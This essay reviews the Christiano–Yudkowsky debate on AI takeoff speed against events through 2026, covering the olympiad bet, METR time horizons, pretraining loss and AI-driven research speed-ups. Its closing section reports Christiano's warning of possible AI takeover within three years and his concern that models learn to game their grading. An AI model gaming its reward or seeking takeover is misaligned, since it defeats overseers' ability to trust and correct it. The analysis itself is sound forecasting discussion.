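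Several readers had told Christiano in 2022 that the 4% was badly set. One argued that the olympiad's organisers don't try to make problems hard for machines, and cited problem 3 from 2005, an inequality that a suitable program could prove in one line. This reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold. Christiano conceded much of this. He guessed that there might be a 10% chance of such an inequality being the hardest problem in one of four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Those guesses alone give a 5% chance, which is more than the 4%.

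Another reader, who had won a high silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a harder competition, made the opposite criticism. The reader argued that five of the six problems in the 2015 exam were of types that a specialised program might manage, so such a program could score 35 points and win gold with no hope of solving the combinatorics in problem 6. In 2025, the AI systems won gold with 35 points and failed to solve problem 6, but they were general language models, not the collection of special-purpose solvers the reader had in mind.

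Mowshowitz says the outcome of the bet is not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. But Christiano also gave a separate probability for a gold medal, and he lost on that forecast. His account of which problems would be difficult held up. In his comment before the 2025 contest, he listed what he had thought an AI might manage: problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables, and some kinds of equation. In 2025, AI solved problems 1 and 4, as well as problem 2, which was geometry. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics, and none did at that contest.

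### How much one bet can show

Christiano warned against reading much into the bet, which he called mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for theorem-proving, so the result would be little evidence about deep facts of intelligence. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. Theorem-proving had attracted little money, so it was a poor test of his claim that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields.

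One commenter thought that even one bit was far too much. If Yudkowsky won, this reader would multiply Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's by about 1.05, not by 2. Someone who began by trusting them equally would then give Yudkowsky 51% of the weight instead of 67%. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He explained that the factor of 2 is correct for the two probabilities, but that each came from a few hours' thought, and people want to know whose model of the world is right. Yudkowsky had reached his 16% by doubling a public forecast, so it depended little on his theory of how minds work.

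A gold medal does not especially support Yudkowsky's view if people with ordinary views of AI thought it as likely as he did. One reader who took his side of the bet in 2022 did so for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of gold above 16%. Another reader put it at 30%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

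Some other forecasters did worse than Christiano. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Subject experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold by the time one did, close to Christiano's figure. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. If the two questions are treated as equivalent, Christiano scored about 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters, a larger margin than his loss to Yudkowsky. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their views on the long-run risk of catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt that a better forecast about the olympiad is strong evidence of being right about that risk.

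Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the result taught little even about AI's mathematical ability. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five solved problems of 2025 between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 Google had announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The five easier problems were therefore no harder than problems AI had already solved, and problem 6 was far beyond any system. The group was impressed by the reliability of the new models, which submitted one proof for each of the five problems and made no logical slips.

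Epoch AI's argument is convincing about what people learned in July 2025, but the bet was about how surprising a gold medal would be to people in 2022. Much of that surprise came before July 2025. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, forecasters' median date for olympiad gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and to 2026 by July 2024. The difficulty ratings do show how much the yes-or-no result depended on luck. A normal paper has two hard problems, and on such a paper the same models might have solved only four problems and won silver. In 2024, bad luck had left AI one point short of gold.

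Christiano's general picture also fits the order of events better than his forecast did. The result came earlier than he expected, but there was some warning, because a weaker system had reached silver standard a year before the stronger ones reached gold. The evidence is mixed on his reason for promising to move towards expecting a discontinuous takeoff. OpenAI's researchers credited a research breakthrough, which doesn't sound like smooth scaling, but they also said they had done very little work specific to the olympiad and had mostly kept training general models.

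## Takeoff and timelines checked against events since ChatGPT

Before settling on the olympiad, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a new result. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky shared a paper about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. If the result was real, he wrote, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI. DeepMind had put serious effort into MuZero, the program EfficientZero built on, and another team had apparently surpassed it by a wide margin.

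EfficientZero's scores were nearly three times the previous best, but Yudkowsky thought that ratio was a poor measure of how big the leap was. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to reach the same score, and Gwern guessed about four times as many as EfficientZero had used.

Christiano found a gain of fourfold or more believable and not very surprising. DeepMind had not tuned MuZero for so little data, and the previous record belonged to a program from a much smaller academic group. EfficientZero mostly combined that program's method of predicting the game with MuZero's method of searching through moves. By Christiano's rough estimate, results on the benchmark had improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years. He also objected to scoring isolated surprises. Yudkowsky could gain from an event that Christiano thought 10% likely only if he had given it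 a higher probability himself and did not lose as much in the other 90% of cases, when nothing dramatic happens.

The exchange did produce a usable test of Christiano's view. He agreed that it depended on transformative AI coming out of mainstream research, with far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. A major application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge it. Events have mostly matched his view. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and today's strongest systems come from the same heavily funded line of work on language models. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that much of the funding came after the method had been shown to work. In 2021 Christiano himself described language modelling as not very competitive and thousands of times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

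The debaters also disagreed about how often technology jumps. AI Impacts had found ten large discontinuities across 38 historical trends, measuring each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its results don't give a base rate. A reader, Nuño Sempere, tried to estimate the rate without that selection and got 24%. Shah argued that the figure for AI should be far lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for the chance that his reasoning was wrong. He saw nothing in AI comparable to the entirely new physics used in nuclear weapons, which gave people a reason to expect a jump in advance.

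Many of the ten jumps were in features of little practical value. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells six times higher than any earlier weapon, but achieved little militarily. Others came from crossing thresholds, and these fit Yudkowsky's view better. For example, the first aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic nonstop was immediately much faster than any ship. In any case, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which was higher than either base rate.

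### Have abilities improved smoothly?

The best-known measure of AI progress since the debates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The first three doubling times in the table come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

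| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend to 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

A gradualist can point out that nothing here looks like a jump from chimpanzee to human. Greenblatt thought a very large jump was possible in 2025 because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but none came. The curve has also become much steeper, though, so anyone who extrapolated the old trend would be badly wrong by now.

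Ajeya Cotra, a participant in the 2021 debates who now works at METR, tried such an extrapolation. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. She then expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but at face value her January forecast was closer than her March one.

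The horizon estimates are imprecise, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The curve is also an unreliable guide to whether progress was smooth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI ability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, so people can argue indefinitely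 about whether a given advance was a jump.

The speed-up may not be general either. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the reward for training. Designing evaluations needs judgment, and METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ngo predicted a similar pattern in 2021, with theorem-proving and programming well ahead of other tasks.

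### The break in pretraining loss

The best evidence for a sudden change comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(each token),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses on a sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that this stage creates.

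According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

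Yudkowsky's side can point to this as a sharp break in one of the most crowded and expensive fields in the world, where Christiano's argument implies breaks should be rare. Yudkowsky himself drew a different lesson, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He had made the same complaint about GPT models in 2021, and it has held up well, since nobody knew beforehand that the ability to produce new mathematics would appear at a loss of 0.76.

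Christiano's side has two answers. The first is that a change of slope is not a jump in level. When a reader suggested to him after the debates that new ideas usually change the slope, he called that broadly compatible with his view. The second is that the break may have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president's description of the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the fast period makes up for the slow one. Mowshowitz similarly reads the figures as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. That partly supports Yudkowsky's opinion in 2021 that enlarging GPT-3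 would not be enough, although no single discovery took the place of scaling.

Two broad indexes of ability, Epoch's ECI and METR's MCI, stayed on trend and do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response from Anthropic, Kaplan notes that loss leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. Christiano's claim was always about useful abilities, so the indexes are a fairer test of it than loss, and so far they support it.

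### AI that is mediocre at AI research

Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. AI has clearly reached the mediocre stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

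In November, a sequel with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave success rates. Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

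Naam (2026) uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's curve overstates what the models can do. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that AI will succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks in September 2026. That is 133 times as long as Naam's estimate from OpenAI's real work, which is about 12 minutes. Some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a gap that large suggests that long benchmark horizons are weak evidence of reliability in ordinary research.

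Partial automation can still speed up a laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

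In a comment on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's progress on the ECI could have doubled in speed in late 2025 because of an advance OpenAI had already made. The change looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its own progress roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited AI agents for that earlier speedup.

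Even if METR is right about a twofold speed-up, it may not lead to a runaway one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) breaks that question into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than expected. The second could still fail, because experiments need computing power that extra labour can't supply. A twofold speed-up rules out only the view that this shortage would hold research back immediately. Davidson therefore now considers full automation soon much more likely, but a runaway speed-up after it only moderately more likely.

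Christiano can fairly say that events so far have come in the order he expected. Yudkowsky can answer that the nuclear pile in his analogy is also mediocre just below the threshold, so the present stage counts against him only if a long and visible middle period follows.

### Economic growth

World output still grows at about 3% a year, so nothing has triggered Christiano's output-doubling test in either direction. The evidence does allow a calculation of what he now needs. If growth was 3% a year up to the end of 2026, a four-year doubling requires the following:

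| Four-year doubling complete by the end of | Growth needed each year from 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 83% |
| 2028 | 37% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2030 | 19% |

AI has begun to settle famous mathematical questions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that an AI might prove the hypothesis before the world ends. He had also expected AI to be impressive in the laboratory but barely visible in the growth figures, which describes 2026 fairly well.

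Christiano's defenders can say that a proof is worth little money, and that AI already matters economically where it is useful. For example, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. His defenders can also say that the world economy would be growing at about 3% a year before either kind of takeoff. That is true if transformative AI is ten years away. But the nearer it is, the more each year of ordinary growth counts against his view, which requires several years of much faster growth first.

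### Could one project hold the secret?

Yudkowsky thought the decisive step might be a discovery that one group makes and others lack. The past two years have brought real discoveries, but the leads they gave were short. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's reasoning models put it ahead of its rivals in 2024, and Anthropic took the lead after its own speed-up about a year later. Even an idea that doubled the pace of progress did not give OpenAI anything like a decisive advantage.

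A lag of a year also falls within Yudkowsky's estimate that rivals would follow the first AGI within three months to two years. Close competition was part of his case for danger, so it refutes only the picture of a lone project far ahead. The companies behave as if they have secrets. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing losses gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI. If one laboratory had a much larger insight, outsiders would probably learn of it late.

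### Later views on takeoff and timelines

Early opinion after ChatGPT leaned towards gradualism. Scott Alexander, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), called progress "brisk but still gradual" and took some comfort from it, because people could learn from and work with weaker AIs before a lethal one arrived. He noted that Soares still worried that a training run would at some point produce general intelligence by accident. The researcher Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), found progress "fast, but smooth". He expected abilities to grow more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, "though not necessarily more slowly", which is why the name "slow takeoff" can mislead. Pope was responding to a 2023 podcast interview, and neither essay assesses Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

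Smooth progress has turned out to be compatible with much shorter timelines. In 2022 Shah guessed that the chance of dangerous systems would reach 10% in 2030, and Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. In 2023 Alexander imagined AI at the level of human geniuses in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

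Christiano's views have also changed a lot. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, so he hasn't conceded that Yudkowsky was right about takeoff. But the short timeline counts against the economic half of his old view. For a four-year doubling to come before a takeover at the end of 2029, world output would have to start growing by 25% a year almost immediately. Otherwise the takeover would happen while the economy still looked fairly normal, as Yudkowsky said it would.
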